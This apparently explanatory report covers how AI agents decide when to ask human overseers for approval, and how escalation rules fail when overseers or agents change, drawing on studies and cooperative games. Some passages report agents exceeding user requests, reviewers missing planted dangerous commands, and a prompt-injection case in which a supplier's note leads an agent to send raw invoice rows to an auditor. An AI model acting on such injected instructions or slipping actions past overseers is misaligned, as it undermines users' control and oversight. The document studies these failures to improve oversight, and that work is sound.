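Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B decide when to escalate. Its predictions improved, but it escalated less often and so implemented too many of them. Telling it the costs also helped little unless it could reason about them. With both, it still made the wrong choice about one time in five.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model scored 100% in eleven of twelve tests and 98.3% in the other. It also scored 100% on film preferences, which weren't in its training data.

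Without the signal, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model followed the same steps but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When the cost ratio is very high or very low, almost any guess in that range leads to the right decision. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the invented figure nearly always led the model to act, and it was right in only 48% to 68% of cases. The training had taught the model to apply a threshold, which is useful if another system can supply a trustworthy estimate of accuracy, but not to recognise when it was likely to be wrong.

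Another approach, from *CONTRA* (2026), gives the agent a procedure for finding questions whose answers would change how a program behaves. The procedure uses each reply to choose the next question or to stop. With the same underlying model, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did by itself, and had a better overall balance between missing necessary questions and asking needless ones.

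### Learning to ask and oversee together

All of these remedies change only the agent. Overman and Bayati instead trained the agent and the overseer together, using the shared reward that satisfies the conditions of their theorem.

The researchers began with a simple simulation on a 10-by-12 grid. A program learned an efficient route to a goal, and they then placed lava across the route in three places. The route stayed fixed, so the program on its own would walk through all three. A second layer could ask before each step, and a simulated human could oversee. If both happened, a random safe move replaced the planned one, because the simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way. Both players lost 50 points if the program entered lava, and the penalty for asking or overseeing was 0.1 points each.

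The two players learned separately by trial and error. Within 2,500 rounds, the rate of lava accidents fell from about 15% to zero. By the end of training, the agent asked and the human oversaw on about 28% of steps, down from about half.

In another version, asking carried a penalty of 0.05 for the agent alone, and overseeing carried a penalty of 0.5 for the human alone. There were still no accidents, but the agent now asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw on only 32%, so at least a fifth of the requests went without oversight. Although the lava was in the same place, a request was now weaker evidence that the human needed to step in, just because the agent's penalty for asking had become small.

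The larger experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and smart locks. In one, a user hosting a party at 8 p.m. wants the assistant to give door access to everyone invited by email. The two risky steps are deciding who was really invited and deciding when access should end, which the user didn't specify. Asking and overseeing each deduct 3 points, and a mistake at either risky step deducts 40. Asking and overseeing only at those two steps earns about 21 points on average. Never asking loses 32, and asking at every step loses about 18.

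Overman and Bayati trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one to act as the agent and one to play the human. They trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on 30 others. Across ten runs, the average test score rose from about −20 to +8.4. By the end, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

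Most of the improvement in the agent's requests came from asking less often at safe steps. Before training, it asked at about 85% of risky steps, but also at 40% to 50% of safe ones. Training raised the ratio of the risky-step rate to the safe-step rate from about 2 to about 25, so a request became much stronger evidence of risk. The ratio varied between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. In three runs the agent never asked at a safe step, while in another it asked at 19.3% of them, which gives a ratio of about 5.

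These decisions were easy in that the models rarely had to weigh a close case. Even the mildest risky step carried an expected loss of at least 9 points, compared with a combined 6 for asking and oversight, so the models mainly had to tell risky steps from safe ones. Oversight also always prevented the accident, whereas Anthropic's human testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

The experiment also doesn't show whether an overseer can learn to treat a request as evidence. The model playing the human received the same task description as the agent and wasn't told whether the agent had asked. At the smart lock's second risky step, both prompts mentioned that the user had given no end time. Two copies of one model could therefore coordinate by reacting to the same sentence in the same way. A person might react differently, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future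 work.

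## Why does a rule that was optimal with one overseer fail with another?

Overman and Bayati's agent and overseer learned together, so each ended up with a rule that suited the other. In ordinary use, the overseer changes. A colleague takes over for the weekend, or a company sells the same agent to a hospital and a games studio. The agent's escalation rule may be wrong for the new overseer even if she is as competent as the old one.

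Suppose an agent sorts its proposed actions into three kinds. It judges 60% clear, and none of these is harmful. It judges 30% doubtful, and one in five of these is harmful. It judges the other 10% bad, and all of these are harmful. The team gains 100 from each harmless action that goes ahead, loses 300 from each harmful one, and gets zero from each stopped one. Each request for approval lowers the team's total by 5. The overseer can then inspect the action, which lowers the total by another 5 and shows for certain whether the action is harmful.

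The agent might work with any of three overseers. The inspector inspects every request and stops the harmful actions. The stopper stops everything the agent asks about, and the approver approves it all. The table gives the average value per proposed action, with each overseer's best result in bold:

| Agent's rule | Inspector | Stopper | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asks about doubtful and bad actions** | **80** | 58 | 34 |
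| **Asks about bad actions only** | 65 | **65.5** | 35.5 |
| **Never asks** | 36 | 36 | **36** |

Clear actions go ahead without a request in every cell and contribute 0.6 × 100 = 60. Without requests, doubtful actions add 0.3 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300) = 6, and bad actions subtract 0.1 × 300 = 30. An agent that never asks therefore scores 60 + 6 − 30 = 36 with any overseer.

An agent that asks about doubtful and bad actions makes 40 requests per 100 actions. The inspector lets the harmless ones through, which adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24. Requests and inspections subtract 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the total is 60 + 24 − 4 = 80. The stopper blocks the harmless actions too, so the 24 is lost, but there is no deduction for inspections and the total is 60 − 2 = 58. The approver lets through everything the agent would have done without asking, so the requests only reduce the total, from 36 to 34.

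If the agent asks only about bad actions, it makes 10 requests per 100 actions and takes the doubtful ones without asking. The inspector's total is 60 + 6 − 1 = 65. The stopper's is 65.5, because it doesn't waste effort inspecting actions that are certain to be harmful. The approver's is 36 − 0.5 = 35.5.

Each overseer has a different best rule. The agent could ask about other combinations of actions, such as all of them, but none of these beats the figures in bold. The three pairs in bold are also person-by-person optima. For example, if the agent asks only about bad actions, the score would fall if the stopper started to inspect, or if the agent asked the stopper about doubtful actions. A developer who tested that pair by changing one side at a time would find no improvement, although a different pair scores 80.

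The ranking of the rules also reverses. Asking about doubtful and bad actions ranks first with the inspector, second with the stopper and last with the approver. Never asking is best with the approver but gives up 44 points per action with the inspector.

### What can differ between overseers

The labels "stopper" and "approver" describe what an overseer does, not why. Suppose that the agent designed for the inspector, which asks about doubtful and bad actions, goes to four new overseers, each of whom differs from the inspector in one respect:

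| New overseer | Value with this agent | Best rule for her | Value with that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks every request concerns a bad action | 58 | Ask about bad actions only | 65.5 |
| Catches only 60% of harmful actions when she inspects | 60.8 | Ask about bad actions only | 65.5 |
| Objects to one in six of the "clear" actions | 40 | Ask about everything | 64 |
| Reads 10 requests per 100 actions and approves the rest | 45.5 | Ask about bad actions only | 65 |

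The overseer in the top row believes that every request concerns a harmful action, perhaps because her last agent asked only about bad ones. Under this agent's rule, only 40% do. She stops everything, which would be right if her belief were correct. This failure is the easiest to repair, because once she learns the rule she can inspect as well as anyone, and the value rises to 80. Tong's myopic operator makes the opposite mistake and infers too little from a request.

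Telling an overseer the agent's rule doesn't help if she differs in skill. The overseer who catches 60% of harmful actions is already making her best response, since stopping every request would lower the value to 58, but the agent's rule doesn't suit her. On these figures, an overseer needs to catch about 70% of harmful actions before requests about doubtful ones are worthwhile. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of planted commands, and an inspector with that record would score 38.5 with this agent, barely more than if it never asked. Slow inspection causes the same problem. If the penalty for inspecting were 50 instead of 5, she should still inspect, for a value of 62, but the team would do better if the agent asked only about bad actions and she stopped them.

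The same problem arises in research on *learning to defer*, in which an AI system hands a case to a human expert when the expert is more likely to be right. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time on both invoices and code changes, which are equally common. One expert is right on 95% of invoices and 60% of code changes, so the system learns to hand over the invoices, and together they are right 87.5% of the time. A second expert is right on 60% of invoices and 95% of code changes. If the system still hands over the invoices, accuracy falls to 70%, below the 80% it would achieve alone.

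Tailor and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Defer to a Population* that earlier systems assumed a known expert and needed retraining when the expert changed. Their system instead uses a small sample of a new expert's decisions to estimate where that expert is reliable, and adjusts which cases it hands over. They tested it on image recognition tasks, including traffic signs and skin lesions. The system adapts to differences in skill but not to differences in how people read a request, because the expert in these tasks simply makes the decision.

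The overseer in the third row has different *goals*. Perhaps some actions that the agent considers clear send data to an outside service, which she counts as harm. These make up 10% of all actions, and each is worth −300 to her instead of 100, so the value drops by 40. She can't recover any of this by inspecting requests more carefully, because the agent never asks about those actions.

A milder example comes from Overcooked, a video game that researchers often use to test teamwork. Two cooks share a kitchen and score points by serving soups. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with partners who all made onion soup, the most efficient choice. When paired with a human cooking tomato soup, it spoiled the soup. By the game's scoring the human was mistaken, but a person might reasonably dislike onions, and an assistant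 should adapt to that.

The last overseer differs in *attention*. This agent sends her 40 requests per 100 actions and she reads a quarter of them, so the value is a quarter of 80 plus three-quarters of 34, or 45.5. She would read every request from an agent that asked only about bad actions, so the same person is an inspector for one agent and mostly an approver for another. The 45.5 assumes that actions go ahead when she doesn't read the request. If they didn't, the value would be 63.5.

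An overseer who stops nearly everything may have misunderstood the rule, may be unable to tell good actions from bad, or may care more about harm than the designer assumed. A team can't use a log of approvals to tell which of these problems it has.

### Literal and teaching overseers

An agent can also misread its overseer when it tries to learn from her answers. A *literal* overseer judges the case in front of her, while a *pedagogic* overseer chooses the answer or example that will teach the agent most.

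Suppose files have three levels of sensitivity. The overseer protects only level 3, levels 2 and 3, or all three, and the agent considers these equally likely. She forbids the agent to delete a level 3 file. If she were teaching, she would have picked the least sensitive file she wanted to protect, so the agent could conclude that level 1 and 2 files can be deleted. If she is literal, and objected to whichever protected file happened to come up, there is a 45% chance that she protects level 2 and an 18% chance that she protects level 1.

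An agent that mistakes a literal overseer for a teaching one will delete those files without asking, while one that makes the opposite mistake will ask when it doesn't need to. With the payoffs above, the needless request and inspection lose 10, whereas a harmful deletion loses 300.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the literal assumption is the more robust one in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff, and their experiments with human data supported this. The argument needs only three steps. Let the literal agent be the best reply to a literal overseer, the pedagogic overseer the best reply to that agent, and the pedagogic agent the best reply to that overseer. If V(overseer, agent) is the shared payoff, then

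V(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ V(pedagogic, literal) ≥ V(literal, literal) ≥ V(literal, pedagogic).

Each inequality holds because one party responds optimally to the other. The best and worst combinations both include a pedagogic agent, so combinations with a literal agent rank between them.

The chain also applies with the roles reversed, to an overseer interpreting an agent's requests. If she reads a lot into them without knowing whether the agent chose them to inform her, she risks the worst combination. This supports the earlier conclusion that an overseer with no record and no description of the rule should stay close to her own estimate, but it gives her no reason for caution once she knows the rule.

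### When the agent changes and the overseer doesn't

A software update to the agent can make it work badly with an overseer it previously worked well with, even if the overseer hasn't changed. In the table, changing the overseer means moving along a row, and updating the agent means moving along a column.

Suppose the stopper has been working with an agent that asks only about bad actions, for a value of 65.5. An update makes the agent ask about doubtful actions as well. With an overseer who inspects, the value would now be 80. But the stopper still stops every action the agent asks about, as she had good reason to do before the update, and the value falls to 58.

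The opposite update is harder to notice. If the inspector's agent stops asking about doubtful actions, the value falls from 80 to 65. But the inspector now receives a quarter as many requests, and all of them concern harmful actions, compared with 40% before, so the agent seems to have improved if she judges it by its requests. Meanwhile, the share of harmful actions among those it takes without asking has risen from zero to 6.7%.

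*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may make the wrong decision for some of them.

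In a test of the idea, paid online workers played a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, Marvin judged whether an object was defective. The worker could accept the judgement, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

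After 75 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to judge correctly. The first group earned more than they would have without an update. The second group earned less, although their assistant had become more accurate, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

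A worker who knew exactly where the original Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents a round. If all the new errors fell on objects on which she had learned to trust Marvin, and she didn't adjust, she would earn 0.2 cents. Once she had learned the new pattern, she would earn 3.4 cents. Workers in the experiment could recover because they saw the result of every round. An overseer who rarely hears about the actions her agent took without asking would take much longer to recover.

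Bansal and colleagues measure *compatibility* as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. They trained simple models on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000, to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The retrained models were better in every case, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. These are small models from 2019, and the figures may not apply to current agents. The problem applies more widely, though, because ordinary training doesn't specifically preserve the successes that a user has come to rely on.

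An update's compatibility also depends on the user. A new error does no harm if it occurs where she never trusted the system, so Bansal and colleagues define a version of compatibility relative to one person's beliefs. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends this by adapting the penalty for new errors to each user.

In escalation, an update can change more than the agent's errors. The stopper's new agent still asks about every harmful action that the old one asked about, and about some that the old one missed, so the update is perfectly compatible if judged only by the dangers the agent catches. It fails because a request now means something different. Changing the underlying model can have the same effect, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that even models from one family can have very different thresholds for asking.

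### Evidence from cooperative games

Researchers who train AI agents for cooperative games have measured this kind of failure for years. An agent trained in *self-play* learns by playing with copies of itself, and researchers then test it in *cross-play* with partners it didn't train with. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between self-play and cross-play scores as a measure of how far agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

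If the three matched pairs in the escalation table had trained together, their self-play average would be 60.5. The six mismatched pairs average 44.1, so the gap is 16.4. A small gap doesn't prove that a rule is good, because agents that never asked would have a gap of zero but score only 36 with every overseer.

The most studied game is Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents by one of the best self-play methods of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but only 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean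 "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. With a self-play agent, the players averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of the games ended early because the team had made too many mistakes. With an agent trained to avoid some arbitrary conventions, they averaged 15.75 points, and 45% of the games ended early. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that were trained the same way and differed only in their random starting conditions, so a high score with similar agents did not guarantee a high score with people.

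A follow-up, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), tested agents from several training methods with a wider range of partners. One partner hinted mainly by rank, another mainly by colour, and a third imitated records of human play:

| Training method | Own partner | Hints by rank | Hints by colour | Imitates humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
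| Other-Play | 24.14 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.10 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

All three agents score about 24 with their own partners, so self-play scores don't distinguish them. Their ranking with other partners depends on the partner, as in the escalation table. The Other-Play agent does far better with the partner that hints by rank, which was trained the same way, and the Off-Belief Learning agent does far better with the partner that hints by colour.

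The same paper includes a game that is closer to an approval request. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching on a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Self-play agents learn to use the light and earn 10 points with their own partners. But the light means "dog" in some pairs and "cat" in others, so when researchers mixed the pairs, about half the combinations earned 10 and the rest lost 10. The average was therefore about 0, which is worse than ending the game at once. Showing the pet earns 5 points with any sensible partner, because Bob doesn't need to know what the light means.

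These results are old, and both agents and tests have since changed. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players from more than 100,000 two-player Hanabi games on one website. The stand-ins average 22.76 points with each other. The Off-Belief Learning agent averaged 21.04 with the stand-ins, and a self-play agent averaged 10.16.

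Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, without special training for the game. It averaged 5.43 points, and 9.91 when its instructions described the conventions that players on the website use. In both cases it scored zero in at least half of its games. In three-player games the description made almost no difference (14.38 points without it and 14.62 with it). The model played only 100 games and is now well out of date, but the result suggests that describing a convention won't always prevent misread requests, because someone can have a correct description and still fail to apply it.

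Experience can make a player harder to coordinate with. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired anonymous Hanabi players with strangers, AI agents and experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. Overall, the two AI agents did better with these varied partners than the experts did. The agents tended to do best with non-experts, while the experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts. This pattern is tentative because there were few games in each group. One possible explanation is that part of an expert's skill consists of conventions that only other experts share. If so, an overseer with years of practice on one agent might find a new agent harder to read than a beginner would.

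### Human partners in Overcooked

In Hanabi most failures come from misread messages, while Overcooked shows the effect of skill and habits. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), 60 people played in five kitchens, each with one of three agents. One agent had learned by self-play, one with a population of other agents, and one by practising with a model of human play. The last did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

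The self-play agents had learned habits that worked only with agents like themselves. In one kitchen with two pots, an agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents expected everyone to go round in the same direction and kept colliding with people who didn't. A planning program that Carroll and colleagues tested with a simulated human failed because it assumed its partner would move as efficiently as possible, and the simulated human was much slower. An agent that assumes its overseer's inspections are perfect overestimates the overseer's skill in the same way.

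People also compensated for some of the agents' faults by working out which route an agent insisted on and keeping out of its way. This may be why the differences were smaller with real people than with simulated ones. The table of inspectors, stoppers and approvers leaves out this kind of adaptation because its overseers never change. A real stopper might notice that many of the actions she stops are harmless, and start inspecting. But this would be hard to notice, because stopping an action usually prevents her from seeing what it would have done.

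More recent work suggests that practice on many different tasks doesn't remove the problem. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents by self-play in many computer-generated settings, but the agents still formed different conventions. In a simple task where two agents had to meet at the same goal, they did well with new locations but worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had also practised with a range of partners. By analogy, a coding agent that has worked on thousands of projects with one kind of overseer may still have a rule that suits only that kind.

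The agent that practised with varied partners also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it was holding an onion and could reach two pots. With a skilled partner, it used the nearest pot and relied on the partner to complete the soup. With an unskilled one, it used the other pot to make sure that at least one soup got started. The right choice depended on the partner, just as whether an agent should ask or act in a doubtful case depends on the overseer.

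Some differences between agents don't affect how well they cooperate. Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative game, using 11 versions of the program that differed in technical details. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, nearly as well as independently trained agents from the same version, which scored 4.89. The experiment covers only one game and one method, and it left out 11 other versions whose agents played badly even with their own training partners.

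### How far the games resemble approval requests

In Hanabi, one player knows something the other needs, and hints are scarce, as an overseer's attention is. These are the two features that matter most for escalation. In the version of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues used, by contrast, both players see the whole kitchen. The failures in that game concern who does what, so they are better evidence about skill and goals than about what a request means.

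An approval request is much harder to misunderstand than a Hanabi hint because it is written in words. No overseer will read "May I delete this table?" as an instruction to run the tests, so a collapse like the one from 23.97 points to 2.52 is unlikely. Mistakes of degree are more likely, such as treating a 40% chance of harm as certainty. But the agent doesn't put into words what it means by staying silent, or by asking about this action instead of the last one, so an agent and its overseer can disagree about what these choices mean without noticing.

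Hanabi's scoring also exaggerates the damage. Under the usual rules, three mistakes reduce the team's score to zero, so a moderate misunderstanding can look like a total failure. Most errors by coding agents are easier to undo, though deleting a company's only copy of its customer records might be comparable. The games may understate the problem in another respect, because their players concentrate on one short task, while an overseer may be answering requests between meetings. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about differences in attention.

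Most of the Hanabi agents started with no knowledge of people and invented their own signals. Language models learn from human writing, so they have much more in common with an overseer before anyone trains them to ask. Joint training can still produce signals that a new overseer would misread. Overman and Bayati trained two language models together and tested them in self-play, with the partners they had trained with. Agents from some training runs asked at safe steps far more often than agents from others. An overseer who had learned from the most selective agent that every request signals a risky step would misread many of the least selective agent's requests.

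## How can an escalation rule be made to work with an unfamiliar overseer?

A developer who sells one agent to thousands of customers can't pick the best rule for each of them. Suppose she thinks the inspector, the stopper and the approver from the earlier example are equally likely. She could judge each rule by its average value, by its worst case, or by its largest *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best rule for a given overseer. The best figure in each column is in bold:

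| Agent's rule | Average | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about doubtful and bad actions | **57.3** | **7.5** | 34 |
| Asks about bad actions only | 55.3 | 15 | 35.5 |
| Never asks | 36 | 44 | **36** |

Asking about doubtful and bad actions does best on average and on regret. Never asking does best in the worst case, because the approver gives the lowest value under every rule and any request to her is wasted. A developer who chose never asking for this reason would gain 2 points with the approver, lose 44 with the inspector, and remove oversight for everyone. The developer would also never discover the mistake, because an agent that never asks can't find out who would have inspected. On these figures, never asking has the highest average only if the developer is more than 98% sure that the overseer approves everything.

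The average would rise from 57.3 to 60.5 if the agent could recognise each overseer and switch to the best rule for her, and to 80 if every overseer could inspect as well as the inspector does. Some overseers lack the skill or time to do that, but in this example helping people respond well could raise the average far more than fitting the agent to them.

The evidence for the possible remedies comes from very different settings:

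| Remedy | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | A card game with software partners |
| Varied training partners | Simple games, some with human players |
| Predicting the overseer's replies | People's recorded decisions about sharing data with agents |
| Rules the overseer sets in advance | Approval requests in a simulated day |
| More informative requests | Approval requests in prepared scenarios |
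| Explaining the agent's rule | Clinicians using a diagnostic aid |
| Showing a track record | A defect-spotting game with feedback |
| Planted tests | Airport screening; with coding agents, only to measure reviewers |
| Spot checks of silent actions | Statistical argument |

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which has produced some of the better Hanabi scores with unfamiliar partners, is designed to prevent private conventions from forming. It starts from a baseline policy, π₀, that acts at random. The agent then learns a new policy, π₁, assuming that all past actions came from π₀ and all future ones will come from π₁.

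A random player is as likely to give a hint about a useful card as about a useless one, so the agent infers nothing from a partner's choice of hint. It still learns what the hint literally reveals, because a card that a random player shows to be green is green. Hu and colleagues first train a belief model to guess the hidden cards from records of random play. Each update to π₁ then has four steps:

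1. The agent reaches a decision with a history h of everything it has observed.
2. The belief model draws a possible set of hidden cards that fits h, as if past moves had been random.
3. The training program tries an action a in this imagined game, lets the partner reply using the current π₁, and stops at the agent's next turn.
4. The program adds the points earned on the way to the estimated value of the best move at that next turn, and shifts its estimate for a towards the total.

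The quantity it is estimating is

Q(a | h) = E[R + V],

where R is the immediate reward, V is the value of continuing with π₁, and the average is over the hidden situations that random past play would make likely. The theory has π₁ choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), so a small T makes it nearly always choose the best one. Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ and T lead to exactly one π₁. Separately trained agents should therefore be compatible, apart from errors in training.

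The procedure can be repeated with π₁ as the new baseline. A level 2 agent interprets a hint as if a sensible but literal player had chosen it, and higher levels infer more from it. Level 1 averaged 20.92 points with its own partner and 13.56 with a program that imitated human players. Level 2 averaged 23.41 and 16.03, and two more levels added less than a point to either score.

At level 1, the overseer would treat each approval request as if the agent had asked at random. This causes no problem in the inspector example, where a randomly chosen action has a 16% chance of being harmful. That is high enough to make inspection worthwhile, so the agent would learn to ask about doubtful and bad actions, and the team would get the full 80. The approach fails in Tong's warehouse because an operator who reads requests as random is the same as the myopic operator.

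The robot could avoid this problem by attaching a photograph of the cracked shelf. Sending the photograph means the same thing whoever does it, like removing the barrier to show Bob the pet in the earlier game. Off-belief learning can find that kind of solution if the agent has a way to show its evidence.

Human Hanabi players rely on much more than the literal content of hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated the exact chance that each card played would fail, given only the visible cards and that literal content. In 425 games between people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this predicted. For off-belief agents, the gap was 1.6 points at level 1 and 21.7 at level 5. A gap doesn't prove that partners had agreed on a code, because it can also arise when partners tend to hint at useful cards.

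Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that on the conventions people and agents share, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, so a higher level doesn't necessarily bring an agent closer to human play. People also used hints about one card to convey something about another, which the agents hardly did at any level. These players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so their habits may reflect what they were taught more than how people play in general.

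The method has other limits. It assumes that players take turns. If they act at the same moment, as in Tong's game, the designer has to impose an order, which may change the result. The agent also doesn't adapt to its partner during a game, as people often do.

### Practising with varied partners

Developers can instead train the agent with many partners who have different habits. Zhang and colleagues first trained a group of agents by self-play, keeping early, middle and late versions of each so that the group included weak players. A new agent then practised with all these versions. It also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. When 73 people played Overcooked with this agent and five others, it earned the highest scores, and people rated it the most likely to adapt to them.

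More variety among training partners doesn't always help. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) produced the most behaviourally diverse group of Overcooked partners they measured, but agents trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. Some differences may not matter for teamwork, such as two cooks taking different routes round a kitchen to do the same job.

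In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) try to get the relevant kind of variety by having a language model describe different styles of play and then write a program for each. A second model watches the program play and judges whether it fits the description. Agents that practised with these partners had the highest average scores in four simulated tasks when paired with new scripted partners. With the hardest partner in Overcooked, their average score was 31.2, compared with 11.2 for the next best method, but the standard deviation across five training runs was 44.6, so the benefit was not reliable. The study also did not test the agents with people.

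A developer could describe overseers the same way, such as "a manager who approves anything under $100" or "an engineer who stops whatever touches customer data". The proportions would matter as much as the variety, because an agent that can't tell its overseers apart learns whatever rule is best for the mix. Teiletche and colleagues also give their agent extra practice with the partners it scores worst with. In the escalation example, the worst-scoring partner is always the approver. If approvers, stoppers and inspectors appeared in a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1, the agent would learn to ask only about bad actions, and the inspectors would lose 15 points each. Giving extra practice where *regret* is highest would avoid this, because no agent can do much better with an approver.

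### Learning from the overseer's replies

An agent that starts with a reasonable rule can adjust it as replies come in. In the example, two replies may be enough, because an overseer who stops a bad action isn't the approver and one who lets a doubtful action through isn't the stopper. Real overseers are less consistent, so an agent would need more replies and could never be certain.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tested how well a language model predicts people's decisions about sharing personal data with an agent. The model received a person's earlier decisions and background, along with suggestions based on people who had decided similarly. Across 7,563 decisions by 181 people, the model was right 85.1% of the time, while always predicting "allow" would have been right 69% of the time. When the model had only one to four earlier queries from the person,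 its accuracy fell to 77.7%.

The model was right 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of decisions it was most confident about. An agent could skip the requests for those decisions, which would cut interruptions by about a quarter but go against what the user would have decided in about one skipped case in 18. The user would also need to know that the agent no longer asks about things it is sure she would allow, because that changes what the remaining requests mean.

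An agent that learns to predict what an overseer will approve, rather than what she would approve if she understood the request, can preserve a misunderstanding that would have been easy to correct. In the same study, when the agent wrongly presented data as necessary for a task, people shared it 78.2% of the time. An agent that learned from those replies would treat the mistake as a preference. Similarly, an agent paired with a stopper who misunderstands its rule would learn to ask only about bad actions, even though explaining the rule to her would do more good.

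Research on learning to defer faces a related difficulty. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) builds a profile of each expert from a small set of past decisions and uses it to predict how that expert would judge other cases. It adapts to new experts in the same way. The earlier *Learning to Defer to a Population* leaves the problem of experts who change after training to future work. Overseers do change, partly in response to the agent. An agent that learns to ask less because its overseer was tired in the afternoon may still ask less the next morning.

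The overseer could also state her preferences in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review them. A third group started by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

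The third group saw fewer prompts than the group that reviewed everything (10.9 instead of 18), but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than that group did and 14.5 points less than the model did. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 went ahead because the person approved them when asked. The designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people approved more. It does suggest that a developer can't count on users to write a usable response rule.

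### What a request should contain

The more information a request includes, the less the overseer's decision depends on what they infer from being asked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. In one of its scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so an overseer can see the problem only by connecting the request to an earlier step.

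Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
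| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display showed the user's original restriction word for word. It also showed, in one place, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It linked this information to the relevant log entries but left the person to judge whether sending the attachment would break the rules.

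Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further. The adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several steps in a chain, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

Some of the drop in unsafe approvals may reflect general caution, because people also refused more safe requests. Whether fewer unsafe approvals are worth the extra refusals depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. In the earlier example, 80 of the 575 requests concern harmful actions, approving a harmful one costs $300, and stopping a harmless one costs $100. At the rates in the study, reviewers with the short description would save about $6,700 compared with approving everything, and reviewers with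 the fullest display would save about $11,200. The extra reading time would cost about $160 at $60 an hour. These savings estimates are probably too high, because people may be less alert when one request in seven is harmful instead of one in two.

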